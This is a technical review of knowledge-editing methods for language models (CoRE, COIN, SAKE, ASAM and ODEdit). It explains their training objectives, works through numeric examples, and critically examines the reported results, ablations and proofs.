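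The experiments limited to 10 tokens of output show more directly that CoRE reduces the effect of related text. MEMIT's success was 5.9 points lower after a related sentence than after a random one, while CoRE's was 1.6 points lower. When the sentence came from the user, the difference was 13.5 points for MEMIT and 7.3 for CoRE.

Some of the penalty's effect could come from making edits weaker. When Park and colleagues raised $\lambda$, success without context tended to fall, while general ability improved and the model repeated itself less. Weaker edits wouldn't obviously improve success after distracting sentences. But a control that shortened the new value by the same amount, without comparing contexts, would show how much of the effect comes from weaker edits.

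On GPT-J, the penalty hardly helps. Harder contexts alone raise success after related sentences from 69.3% with MEMIT to 76.0%, and adding the penalty, which gives full CoRE, raises it to 76.7%. PMET reaches 76.6% with neither change. On zsRE, which has no added text, CoRE stays within two points of MEMIT on all three models.

Park and colleagues attribute CoRE's robustness partly to attention. In Llama-3, the word related to the old object received the most attention in 61.8% of contexts before editing and 57.8% after CoRE. For words related to the new object, the figure rose from 67.1% to 68.8%. But the figures after MEMIT were similar, at 59.1% and 68.5%, so attention explains little of CoRE's advantage here. The two methods differ more when the sentence comes from the user.

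### Learning a fact without the text before it: COIN

CoRE edits one short statement at a time, but new information often comes in paragraphs. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on whole paragraphs with ordinary next-token prediction, then asked about each fact separately. One paragraph says that the activist Marek Edelman spent much of his life working in London and later mentions that he was also a cardiologist. Facts near the end of a paragraph were harder to recall, with word-overlap scores up to 56% lower than for facts at the start.

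Zhou and colleagues call the cause "context reliance". During training, the model predicts each later fact from all the text before it, but a user's question comes without that text. When the researchers put the original text in front of the question, the probability of the right answer almost recovered, even though that text didn't contain the answer.

They explain this by analysing a single training step in a simplified one-layer transformer. Nearly all the attention goes to two earlier tokens, a relevant one such as "Darrieux" and an incidental word from the preceding text. Each token adds to the logits of possible answers in proportion to its weight. If both receive equal attention, the model's normalization gives each a weight of 0.71.

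Suppose "Darrieux" already supports "French" with a strength of 0.71, and the learning rate is 0.8. The training step links both "Darrieux" and the incidental word to "English" with a strength of 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57. When both tokens are present, each has a weight of 0.71, so "English" scores 2 × 0.71 × 0.57 = 0.8 and "French" scores 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, and the edit works. Without the incidental word, the weight of "Darrieux" rises to 1, so "French" scores 0.71 and "English" 0.57, and the edit fails.

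This outcome depends on the step size. With a learning rate above 1, "English" would win in both cases, but the theorem covers only rates at which the result depends on the incidental word. The theorem therefore shows how context reliance can arise, but Zhou and colleagues call this reliance an inherent consequence of gradient-based training. Their experiments do suggest that more training doesn't fix the problem, because the decline remained after 30 steps.

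Another of their results fits this explanation less well. When they trained on each sentence separately, the model had no earlier text to rely on, yet recall was still worse for later facts. They blame pronouns that no longer referred to anything. The later facts may also be vaguer, like the closing remark that people around the world felt Edelman's legacy. Shuffling the sentences before training would separate the effect of position from that of content. They also don't report how much the original text helps an unedited model guess the answers.

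Their remedy, COIN, compares what the model predicts from the full text with what it predicts from only the last $k$ tokens:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}+\frac{\alpha}{T-1}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{1},\dots,x_t)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big)+\beta\,\lVert (W-W_0)K_0K_0^\top\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on a paragraph of $T$ tokens. The second is the divergence between the model's predictions from the full text and its predictions from only the last $k$ tokens, where $k$ is 5 for instruction-tuned models and 10 for others. If the model gives "English" a probability of 0.9 and "French" 0.1 from the full text, but gives each 0.5 from the last five tokens, the divergence is 0.37. The third term limits changes to the edited matrix $W$, especially in directions that are common among the keys $K_0$ from ordinary text.

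Zhou and colleagues describe the third term as equivalent to preserving the matrix's outputs for those keys, but it penalizes changes along the common directions much more heavily. A direction with ten times the squared size of another counts ten times as much in the output error and a hundred times as much in this term. They could have computed the output error exactly from the same stored matrix, $K_0K_0^\top$.

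The table shows instruction-tuned models' F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the right answer from 0 to 100. AKEW and UnKEBench are benchmarks of edited paragraphs.

| Model and penalties | AKEW, sentence completion | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, neither | 51.8 | 42.8 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3, context penalty | 58.6 | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3, weight penalty | 51.8 | 45.0 | 40.7 |
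| Llama-3, both (COIN) | 60.2 | 47.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5, neither | 45.9 | 43.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5, context penalty | 53.9 | 42.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, weight penalty | 46.4 | 45.4 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5, both (COIN) | 52.5 | 47.5 | 35.3 |

The context penalty helps most with sentence completion, where the prompts closely follow the edited text. On AKEW's questions, it slightly lowers the score by itself but adds about two points when combined with the weight penalty. COIN is therefore better at making a fact available without its original context than in a new wording. Word overlap drops by 41.8% between the first and last facts with fine-tuning, compared with 22.9% with COIN.

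On MQuAKE's questions that need several facts, COIN scores 75.9% and plain fine-tuning 71.7%, but these scores count any case where the new answer is more probable than the old one. Plain fine-tuning gave exactly the right answer 5.6% of the time.

A short window can also leave out the subject of the fact. In Edelman's paragraph, "cardiologist" follows the words "He also worked as a", which fill a five-token window if each word is one token. The context penalty then trains the model to predict "cardiologist" after those words with nothing to identify "he", though the same words could begin a sentence about someone else. Zhou and colleagues recognize that a fixed window can leave out needed information, but they don't test whether edits spread to other people. They check for damage with a benchmark of general language ability after 256 edits.

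*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) also leaves out the context at random during training so that models learn to work without it. A dropout rate of 0.9 gave the best average results. In one experiment, locality fell after editing from 97.0% to 85.5% on questions about the edited entity that the new fact shouldn't affect. The experiment doesn't show how much of that fall came from leaving out the context.

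### A fact as a distribution of prompts: SAKE

CoRE and COIN both try to make variants more alike, whereas SAKE shifts them as a group and keeps many of their differences. Scialanga and colleagues argue that editing with a single prompt risks overfitting, because a fact corresponds to a distribution of prompts. For each edit, they had a language model write 100 paraphrases of the prompt. They ran these through the unedited model and recorded the final hidden state. They then ran the paraphrases again, preceded by an instruction not to mention the old object and to repeat the sentence with the new one.

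This gives a source distribution of states that lead to the old answer and a target distribution of states that lead to the new one. SAKE uses optimal transport, which looks for the least costly way to turn one distribution into another. If both distributions are normal, the solution is a linear map:

$$m(h)=\mu_t+A(h-\mu_s),\qquad A=\Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2},$$

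where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the source ($s$) or target ($t$) states. With only one component, $A$ is the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose the source has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A prompt with the state 3, one standard deviation above the source mean, then moves to 13, one standard deviation above the target mean.

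Preserving the differences between prompts seems to matter. When Scialanga and colleagues replaced the map with a single shift from the source mean to the target mean, generality for Llama-2-7B on CounterFact fell from 82.0% to 40.7%. About 50 paraphrases gave most of the benefit. SAKE's generality was higher than ROME's 68.2%, but its locality was lower (85.6% compared with 93.5%). SAKE applies the map only to inputs close enough to the stored prompts, and a larger threshold includes more paraphrases but also more unrelated prompts.

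SAKE can also train on prompts whose answers follow from the edit, each with its own target. For example, after an edit that changes the US president, the answer to a prompt about the president's son should be a different name from the answer to the edit prompt. On questions that combine the edited relation with a second one, SAKE scored 44.3% with Llama-2-7B and ROME scored 27.5%. On questions about other facts about the same subject, which the edit should leave unchanged, SAKE scored 56.9% and ROME scored 29.9%.

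To see whether the extra prompts explain these gains, Scialanga and colleagues gave ten of the implied facts to MEMIT as additional edits. MEMIT's success on other names for the subject was 8.5%, down from 42.4% for ordinary MEMIT. This isn't a fair test of the extra data, though, because the implied facts all concern the same subject, and Duan and colleagues found that such edits interfere with each other.

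### What each objective holds constant

None of these objectives brings keys together directly, as REP does. They differ in the inputs they vary and in what they make alike.

| Method | What varies in training | What training makes alike | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowledgeEditor, MEND | Wording, or the amount of earlier text | Probability of the new answer | Hidden states |
| ROME, MEMIT | Short, mostly unrelated text before the prompt | Average probability of the new answer | Hidden states and the worst context |
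| CoRE | Sentences naming the subject or an object | Hidden states after the edited layer | Wording of the question |
| COIN | Amount of earlier text | Predictions for every next token | Effects of the last few tokens |
| SAKE | Wording, and sometimes implied questions | Mean and covariance of the final states, to match the target | Differences between prompts |

CoRE improves paraphrase scores even though its training never rewords the prompt. This is less surprising given that some of CounterFact's paraphrases also have unrelated text in front of them.

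All of these methods can enforce invariance even when the context should change the answer. After an edit that makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister, the right answer to "In 2018, the prime minister of the UK was" is still Theresa May. If a paragraph used for COIN gives the year more than five tokens before the name, the context penalty encourages the model to predict the name without the year. CoRE penalizes differences between contexts that name the old object and contexts that don't, whether or not the old object is relevant. SAKE would apply its map to the 2018 prompt if the prompt's embedding were close enough to the stored ones.

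CHED can't detect this kind of error because it counts any mention of the old object as a failure. A model that ignored everything before the prompt would do very well on it. A fairer benchmark would include both distracting sentences and contexts that make the unedited model correctly change its answer, such as dates and fictional premises. Training could also include contexts of the second kind, with their own targets, as SAKE does with implied facts. CoRE would also have to exclude them from its distance penalty.

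The effect could extend beyond the edited facts. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examines how much edited models rely on an outside document rather than their own memory when answering questions about unedited facts. AlphaEdit's scores on ordinary locality tests did not guarantee that this balance stayed stable. Most locality tests use unrelated questions with no document, so they would miss such a change.

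## Adversarial variants and a low-rank penalty: the ASAM method

CoRE and SAKE use another language model to write their context sentences or paraphrases. Doing the same for a multimodal edit would also mean generating new pictures. ASAM, which *Beyond Binary Edits* introduced in May 2026, needs neither another language model nor new pictures. It makes variants by slightly changing the vectors that represent the picture and the question, in a direction that makes the new answer less likely. A penalty then pulls the hidden states of these variants together. ASAM is added to an existing editing method, which is WISE in most of the experiments.

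### Making the variants

For each edit, ASAM takes these steps:

1. It turns the picture and the question into vectors and joins them into one long vector $z$.
2. It adds a small random change to $z$, then moves one step in the direction that most increases the loss on the new answer $y^*$.
3. If the total change $\delta$ is longer than a budget $\epsilon$ of 0.001, it shrinks the change to fit.
4. It repeats this from other random starts until it has four variants.
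5. It runs the original and the variants through the model as far as the edited layer, and scales each hidden state there to length 1.
6. It computes the penalty on these five states and adds it, with a weight $\beta$ of 10, to the usual losses for reliability and locality.

Steps 2 and 3 give an approximate solution to

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ -\log p_\theta(y^*\mid z+\delta).$$

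Suppose $z$ had two components and the gradient of the loss were (3, 4), which has length 5. Without the random start, the change would be (0.0006, 0.0008), and it would raise the loss by about 5 × 0.001 = 0.005. The loss on the variants is therefore very close to the loss on the original unless the gradient is very large.

The formula uses the unedited model, which usually doesn't give the new answer anyway. The description of it instead refers to the model's current parameters. This makes more sense because only a partly edited model can have inputs on which the edit is weak.

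### Earlier work on perturbed embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied the gradient step to the word embeddings of film reviews and other texts, then trained a classifier to label the perturbed versions correctly. They noted that a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word, so they proposed the method only as a way to reduce overfitting. They also tested random noise in place of the gradient step, and every adversarial version did better than every random one. In 10,000 dimensions, only about a hundredth of a random vector's length points along the gradient, so random noise barely raises the loss.

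ASAM follows *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025), a paper on making chat models respond equally well to reworded requests. Fu and Barez tested Llama-2-13b-chat on 100 requests with ten paraphrases each and scored the responses with a reward model. The paraphrase that got the worst response tended to lie unusually far from the original request in the model's hidden states. The correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was 0.36, so distance predicts the drop, but only weakly.

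Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), therefore looks for distant variants. An inner loop makes the perturbation as large as possible while limiting how much it changes the loss on the desired response. An outer loop then trains the model to give that response despite the perturbation. The limit is meant to preserve the meaning, since a faithful paraphrase seldom makes the right response much harder to predict.

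ASAM's search instead limits the distance and maximizes the loss, as ordinary latent adversarial training does. Fu and Barez had moved away from that procedure because it doesn't ensure that a perturbed request keeps its meaning.

LAP's results don't show that perturbations are better than real paraphrases. The main measure was how often a judge preferred the model's worst response to GPT-4's. For Llama-3-8B, this rate was 1.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.0% with LAP and 3.1% with training for consistent responses to real paraphrases. On Mistral-7B, LAP and simply adding paraphrases to the training data both reached 1.6%. LAP did best on Llama-2-13B, with 4.0% compared with 2.5% for added paraphrases, but that test used only 40 requests. The scores are also unstable. In the ablation study, LAP scored 5.0% on Llama-3-8B, more than twice its score in the main comparison.

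### The penalty on singular values

ASAM stacks the five scaled hidden states as the rows of a matrix and computes its singular values, $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_5$. These measure how strongly the rows extend along five perpendicular directions. Because each row has length 1, the squares of the singular values always add up to 5, and increasing the largest means reducing the others. The penalty is

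$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\exp(\sigma_j/\tau)},$$

with the temperature $\tau$ set to 4.

If all five states are identical, the largest singular value is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, and the others are zero. Since $\exp(2.24/4)$ is 1.75 and $\exp(0)$ is 1, the penalty is $-\log(1.75/5.75)$, or about 1.19. If the states are all orthogonal, every singular value is 1 and the penalty is $-\log(1/5)$, or about 1.61. The penalty therefore never reaches zero, and going from orthogonal to identical states lowers it by only 0.42, or 4.2 after weighting.

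This loss comes from Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning*. Their method, PMRL, aligns the representations of a clip's video, audio, subtitles and caption without choosing one as the reference. They prove that, if no two representations have a negative cosine similarity, the representations are identical exactly when their Gram matrix, the table of cosine similarities between all pairs, has rank one.

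*Beyond Binary Edits* states the same result without that assumption, which makes the result false. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions, but their Gram matrix also has rank one. Four identical states and one opposite state would still get the lowest possible penalty, 1.19.

This gap is harmless in practice. A perturbation of 0.001 is unlikely to turn a hidden state far from its original direction. To point opposite the other four, a state would first have to pass through a right angle to them, where the penalty is higher, at about 1.28. The loss on the edit would probably also discourage opposite states, since the model should give the same answer for all of them.

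ASAM also lacks a term that keeps the representations of different edits apart, and this omission could matter more. PMRL has such a term for different clips, because otherwise the model could lower the penalty by representing everything alike. ASAM relies on the locality loss instead.

### How much generality improves

The table shows generality on MMEdit, in percent, for single edits with and without ASAM. The editing method ASAM was added to is unspecified for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL.

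| Model | Editing method | Questions | Questions with ASAM | Captions | Captions with ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | WISE | 84.80 | 93.97 | 82.54 | 86.22 |
| BLIP-2 | MEND | 94.17 | 94.65 | 60.30 | 62.60 |
| MiniGPT-4 | WISE | 98.86 | 99.00 | 83.01 | 83.36 |
| MiniGPT-4 | MEND | 95.41 | 95.80 | 59.60 | 61.40 |
| LLaVA | Not specified | 64.00 | 64.67 | 86.14 | 86.15 |
| Qwen2-VL | Not specified | 68.80 | 69.97 | 72.27 | 72.34 |

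The gain of 9.17 points for WISE on BLIP-2's questions is unusually large. The median of the twelve gains is about 0.6 points, and the gains on LLaVA and Qwen2-VL range from 0.01 to 1.17. Each score is an average over five runs, but without the spread between runs we can't tell whether a gain of a few tenths is real. All twelve scores went up, which is some evidence of a small benefit.

WISE had little room to improve with MiniGPT-4 but plenty with LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. If ASAM fixed a general weakness of multimodal edits, we would expect larger gains on those two models.

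On BLIP-2's questions, WISE has an image locality of 8.99%, and ASAM raises it only to 9.73%, so about nine in ten answers to unrelated questions about pictures still change. WISE probably uses its edited copy of the weights for nearly every picture. If so, most of its failures on altered inputs come from the edited copy, where ASAM's penalty can help, rather than from using the original weights.

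ASAM seems to help more after many successive edits. After ten edits to BLIP-2, it raised WISE's generality from 52.33% to 58.33% on questions and from 68.50% to 82.78% on captions, without lowering image locality. The next table gives the results after 100 edits, in percent.

| Task and method | Reliability | Generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, WISE | 48.63 | 34.90 | 88.76 | 7.33 |
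| Questions, WISE with ASAM | 51.20 | 50.90 | 99.23 | 3.38 |
| Captions, WISE | 68.50 | 56.30 | 84.10 | 9.91 |
| Captions, WISE with ASAM | 76.38 | 67.99 | 98.46 | 5.72 |

With ASAM, the model answers altered questions almost as well as the original ones (50.90% versus 51.20%), which is the goal of an invariance objective. But image locality falls from 7.33% to 3.38% on questions and from 9.91% to 5.72% on captions. *Beyond Binary Edits* says locality is maintained, which is true only for text.

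We would expect higher generality and lower image locality if the model relied less on what each picture shows, as in the transient blindness that Han and colleagues described. The objective has no term that keeps different edits apart, which could contribute to this. Testing the model on similar pictures that need different answers would show whether it happens.

ASAM added 5% to WISE's running time on BLIP-2 and 33% on MiniGPT-4, where the time rose from 596 to 791 seconds. Memory use rose by less than 1% on both models.

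### What the adversarial step contributes

The ablations on BLIP-2 vary the source of the variants and the penalty separately. The table shows generality in percent.

| Variants | Penalty | Questions | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (WISE alone) | None | 84.80 | 82.54 |
| Original inputs only | Singular values | 92.00 | 84.14 |
| Retrieved paraphrases | Singular values | 92.00 | 84.93 |
| Adversarial | Cosine similarity | 87.00 | 83.05 |
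| Adversarial | $\ell_2$ norm | 87.67 | 83.00 |
| Adversarial | Singular values (ASAM) | 93.97 | 86.22 |

Without adversarial variants, ASAM reaches 92.00% generality on questions, so the adversarial step accounts for only about 2 of the 9.2 points that ASAM gains over WISE. On captions, it accounts for 2.1 of the 3.7 points gained.

The result for original inputs is puzzling. If all five inputs are exact copies, their hidden states should be identical, so the penalty would stay at 1.19 however the model's weights changed and could not affect training. Yet generality on questions is 7.2 points higher than with WISE alone. Perhaps this version compared several different original inputs, or another training setting differed from the WISE baseline. Running ASAM's code with the penalty weight set to zero would show how much of the gain comes from the penalty. The smallest penalty weight in the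 experiments was 1, which gave 83.29% on captions, not far above WISE's 82.54%.

The retrieved paraphrases added nothing on questions and 0.8 points on captions. This is a weak test of how well real variants would work, because SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model, selected the paraphrases by similarity, which doesn't guarantee the same meaning. They also changed only the text, while MMEdit's generality test changes pictures too. A fairer test would have included reworded questions checked by a person and new pictures of the same scene.

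The choice of penalty matters more than the choice of variants. *Beyond Binary Edits* attributes the low-rank penalty's advantage over cosine similarity to shared structure that singular values capture but pairwise comparisons miss.

A simpler possibility is that the cosine penalty was too weak. Suppose all pairs of states have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and training raises it to 0.9999. A penalty of one minus the cosine falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a factor of 100, while the singular-value penalty's excess over its minimum falls from 0.019 to 0.0018, a factor of about 11. With variants as close as ASAM's, the cosine penalty may hardly affect training unless its weight is much larger. The ablation doesn't vary that weight.

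Another pair of results suggests that differences of two points may be noise. The singular values are small compared with the temperature, so the strength of the weighted penalty depends almost entirely on $\beta/\tau$, and doubling $\tau$ to 8 should have about the same effect as halving $\beta$ to 5. Going from orthogonal to identical states lowers the weighted penalty by 2.2 with $\tau = 8$ and by 2.1 with $\beta = 5$. But generality on captions was 86.02% with $\tau = 8$ and 84.09% with $\beta = 5$, a gap about as large as the whole contribution of the adversarial step.

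ASAM also lacks the random-noise control that Miyato and colleagues ran, and random noise can help a great deal. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added noise to the embeddings while training Llama-2-7B to follow instructions. With noise, a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's 64.7% of the time, up from 29.8% without it. The noise increased the loss on the training data but slightly reduced it on a different dataset, and the model copied less of the training answers' wording. Noise also made the answers longer, and the judge tends to favor long answers, although Jain and colleagues argue that length alone can't explain the gain. Since noise alone can reduce overfitting to exact wording, ASAM's extra two points don't show that the gradient's direction matters.

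### Why the size of the perturbation hardly matters

On BLIP-2's captions, the experiments varied the budget $\epsilon$ from 0.00001 to 0.1. From the smallest budget to the largest, generality was 85.98%, 85.86%, 86.23%, 85.76% and 86.05%. These scores go up and down within half a percentage point, although *Beyond Binary Edits* describes them as rising and then falling. If the variants worked by giving the model harder versions of the question, making them 10,000 times as distant should have had a clearer effect.

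The penalty's gradient may explain why it didn't. Most distance penalties pull two states together less strongly as they get closer, but this one doesn't. Using the gradient that Liu and colleagues derive for PMRL, we calculate that when ASAM's five states nearly coincide, each of the four smaller singular values still gets a downward push of about 0.04, before weighting. A variant at a distance of 0.00001 therefore affects the weights about as strongly as one at 0.001.

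Because of how ASAM treats the original input, this push may not align the variants with it. When ASAM computes the penalty's gradient, it holds the original's hidden state fixed so that the variants move toward the original and not the reverse. But the original passes through the same weights as the variants, so changing those weights moves its hidden state too.

Suppose, ignoring the scaling to length 1, that a layer multiplies its input by 1. The original input is 1 and a variant is 1.001. To bring the variant's output down to 1, training must lower the multiplier to about 0.999. This also lowers the original's output to about 0.999, so the gap between the two outputs is almost unchanged.

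The adversarial step moved the variants in a direction that makes the new answer less likely. Training against that movement would shift the outputs for the whole group the other way, making the new answer more likely. Part of ASAM's penalty may therefore strengthen the edit by an amount that depends little on $\epsilon$. This would help explain the flat results and some of the gain in generality, since stronger edits work on more altered inputs.

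This calculation leaves out most of the network, so it needs a test. One could compare ASAM with ordinary edits that put more weight on the new answer, and with a version of ASAM that lets the gradient pass through the original, but the ablations include neither comparison.

### Perturbed embeddings and real paraphrases

MMEdit's altered inputs are reworded prompts and generated pictures, so ASAM's gains extend beyond its own perturbations. But this doesn't establish that the perturbations represent paraphrases. Replacing "a photo of" with "an image of" replaces whole token vectors. A longer paraphrase has more vectors than the original, so no small change to $z$ can produce it. The worst paraphrases that Fu and Barez found also tended to be far from the original, whereas ASAM searches very close to it.

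*Beyond Binary Edits* defends the variants by arguing that a small enough change to the input changes the output only a little. This defense is weak because a variant that hardly changes the output also poses little challenge. The paper also proposes finding the largest safe budget by increasing the perturbation until a separate model judges that the unedited model's output has changed in meaning. It reports no results from this procedure.

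Even if someone ran the procedure, it could accept the wrong variants. In one of MMEdit's examples, the unedited model calls a barrier a ladder. If a perturbation made the barrier's representation resemble a real ladder's, the output would still be "ladder", so the procedure would accept it. But after the edit, the barrier and the ladder should get different answers, and ASAM would train the model to treat them alike.

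Another way to define the region of acceptable changes is to start from real substitutes. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) uses the convex hull of the vectors for a word and its allowed substitutes, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If "picture" may become "photo" or "image", the region is the triangle between the three vectors. Most points in the triangle still aren't words, but its corners are, and someone has judged that the substitutes keep the meaning.

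*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the embeddings of a text prompt's subject, its relation or all its tokens. It treats the noisy embeddings as neighboring knowledge and penalizes an edit for changing the model's predictions on them. ASAM would instead treat similar vectors as versions of the edited question and train the model to represent them like the original.

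The two views may be compatible, because the noise in *Beyond Local Edits* is much larger, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every component. Perhaps a vector close to the prompt keeps its meaning and a more distant one does not, but neither paper shows how far is too far. With GPT2-XL on CounterFact, the method that preserves old predictions on noisy prompts scored 94.05% on real paraphrases, compared with 95.10% for AlphaEdit. At that noise level, the noisy prompts seem to be poor substitutes for paraphrases, since otherwise preserving their old predictions should have lowered the score more.

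The most useful measurement for ASAM would be how far the hidden states of MMEdit's own reworded prompts and substitute pictures are from the original's at the edited layer. One could compare this distance after WISE alone, after WISE with ASAM, and after WISE with random noise of the same size. If ASAM brought these states closer together and the inputs that moved most were the ones that began to get the new answer, the model would be learning something about real variants from ASAM's perturbations.

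## Invariant risk minimisation applied to editing: the ODEdit method

Su, Wang and colleagues introduced ODEdit in *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* in early 2026. Like ASAM, ODEdit adds training terms to an existing multimodal editor, but it draws on theory about models that must work under conditions missing from their training data, whereas ASAM grew out of research on adversarial examples.

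### Stable and spurious features

A classifier trained on photographs of cows in green fields and camels in deserts may learn to recognize the landscape instead of the animal, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) propose separating the training data into environments, such as photographs from different countries. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows varies, which marks it as spurious, while the link between an animal's shape and its name stays the same.

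Their small regression example shows how this works. The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } v, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

The variance of $X_1$ is also $v$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With $X_1$ alone, the best rule is $Y = X_1$ in both environments, with an average squared error of 10 in the first and 20 in the second. With $X_2$ alone, the best rule is $0.952X_2$ in the first environment and $0.976X_2$ in the second, with errors just under 1. Ordinary training therefore relies mostly on $X_2$. But if something else later changes $X_2$, a rule based on it can fail badly, while $Y = X_1$ still holds.

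Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. Finding the best classifier for each environment at every training step would be slow, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the predictor and $R^e$ is its average loss, or risk, in environment $e$. The number $w$ multiplies every prediction. If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there isn't zero, and the objective penalizes the predictor.

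For the rule $0.952X_2$, the gradient is zero in the first environment and −1.81 in the second, so the penalty is about 3.3. For $Y = X_1$, the gradient is zero in both. Because $Y = X_1$ has a much larger prediction error, it beats $0.952X_2$ only when the weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 8.5.

Both environments are necessary. Among all rules of the form $aX_1 + bX_2$, only $Y = X_1$ and the useless rule that always predicts 0 have zero penalty in both environments. With the first environment alone, infinitely many rules have zero penalty, including the ordinary best fit, which gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91.

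Arjovsky and colleagues also tested the method on colored images of handwritten digits. The model had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Color matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary training and 66.9% with IRM. A model given only grayscale images reached 73.0%.

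### Three risks and a kernel distance

ODEdit has one risk for each of the usual measures of an edit. The reliability risk is the loss on the new answer, and the locality risk is the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions on unrelated inputs. The generality risk compares the last hidden states for original inputs, $z_e$, with those for altered ones, $z_r$:

$$R_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_e,z_e') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z_r,z_r') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_e,z_r), \qquad k(a,b)=\sum_q \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma_q^2}\Big).$$

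The kernel $k$ is largest when two states are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. The whole expression, called the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two distributions are. It doesn't include the new answer, so an altered input gets that answer only if its state ends up close enough to the original input's state.

With one original and one altered input, the discrepancy depends only on the distance between their two states. For a single kernel with $\sigma = 1$, it is 0 when the states coincide, 0.79 when they are 1 apart, 1.98 when they are 3 apart and almost exactly 2 when they are 6 apart. Because it hardly changes at large distances, it provides little gradient for training there. ODEdit therefore sums kernels of several widths.

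When a batch contains several edits, the discrepancy compares the original inputs as a group with the altered inputs as a group, and ignores which altered input belongs to which edit. Suppose two original inputs have states 0 and 10, and their altered versions have states 10 and 0, respectively. The discrepancy is zero even though each altered input matches the wrong edit. The reliability risk doesn't correct this, because it covers only the original inputs.

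Arjovsky and colleagues warned that matching distributions can enforce the wrong invariance. In their regression example, the spread of the useful feature $X_1$ differs between environments, so a method that requires equal distributions would discard it. This is less of a problem for ODEdit as long as the original and altered inputs cover the same facts.

### The total-variation penalty

ODEdit's fourth term comes from Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*. Total variation adds up all the rises and falls of a function. If a loss takes the values 1, 3 and 2 in turn, its total variation is 2 + 1 = 3. Lai and Wang show that, under some conditions, the IRM penalty is a squared form of total variation, and they propose using absolute values instead. With their penalty, ODEdit's objective is

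$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[R_{\text{rel}}+R_{\text{loc}}+R_{\text{gen}}\big] + \lambda_\phi\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\omega|\nabla_\omega R_{\text{edit}}|\big)^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the edited model's parameters, $\omega$ is a classifier that varies with the environment and $R_{\text{edit}}$ is the sum of the three risks. The appendix gives a different version, in which the penalty acts only on the generality risk and the first term leaves that risk out.

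The absolute-value form penalises a single bad environment less. If the gradients in four environments are 0, 0, 0 and 4, the original penalty averages their squares and gives 4, while this one squares their average and gives 1, the same as for four gradients of 1. Lai and Wang want this tolerance because total variation comes from image restoration, where a good method removes noise but keeps sharp edges. But an edit should hold on every wording, so the penalty should catch even one very sensitive wording.

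### What the proof establishes

Su and colleagues want to minimize the worst-case risk, which is the highest loss in any environment. Their main proposition states that, for each setting of the parameters, some weight $\lambda_\phi$ makes the objective above equal to the worst-case risk. The proof chooses

$$\lambda_\phi = \frac{\max_\omega R_{\text{edit}} - \mathbb{E}_\omega R_{\text{edit}}}{\big(\mathbb{E}_\omega|\nabla_\omega R_{\text{edit}}|\big)^2}.$$

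Multiplying this weight by the penalty cancels the denominator and leaves the gap between the worst and average risks, and adding the average risk gives the worst risk. Suppose an edit has losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 on three wordings, so the average is 0.5 and the gap is 0.4. The weight is 4 if the penalty is 0.1 and 20 if it is 0.02.

The proof is correct, but it would also work if the penalty were replaced by any other positive quantity, such as the number of words in the prompt, given the right weight. Calculating the weight requires knowing the worst-case risk, and anyone who knew that could minimize it directly. Lai and Wang, who proved the original version, say that the weight "fills the gap". The proof relies only on total variation being positive whenever there is a gap to fill.

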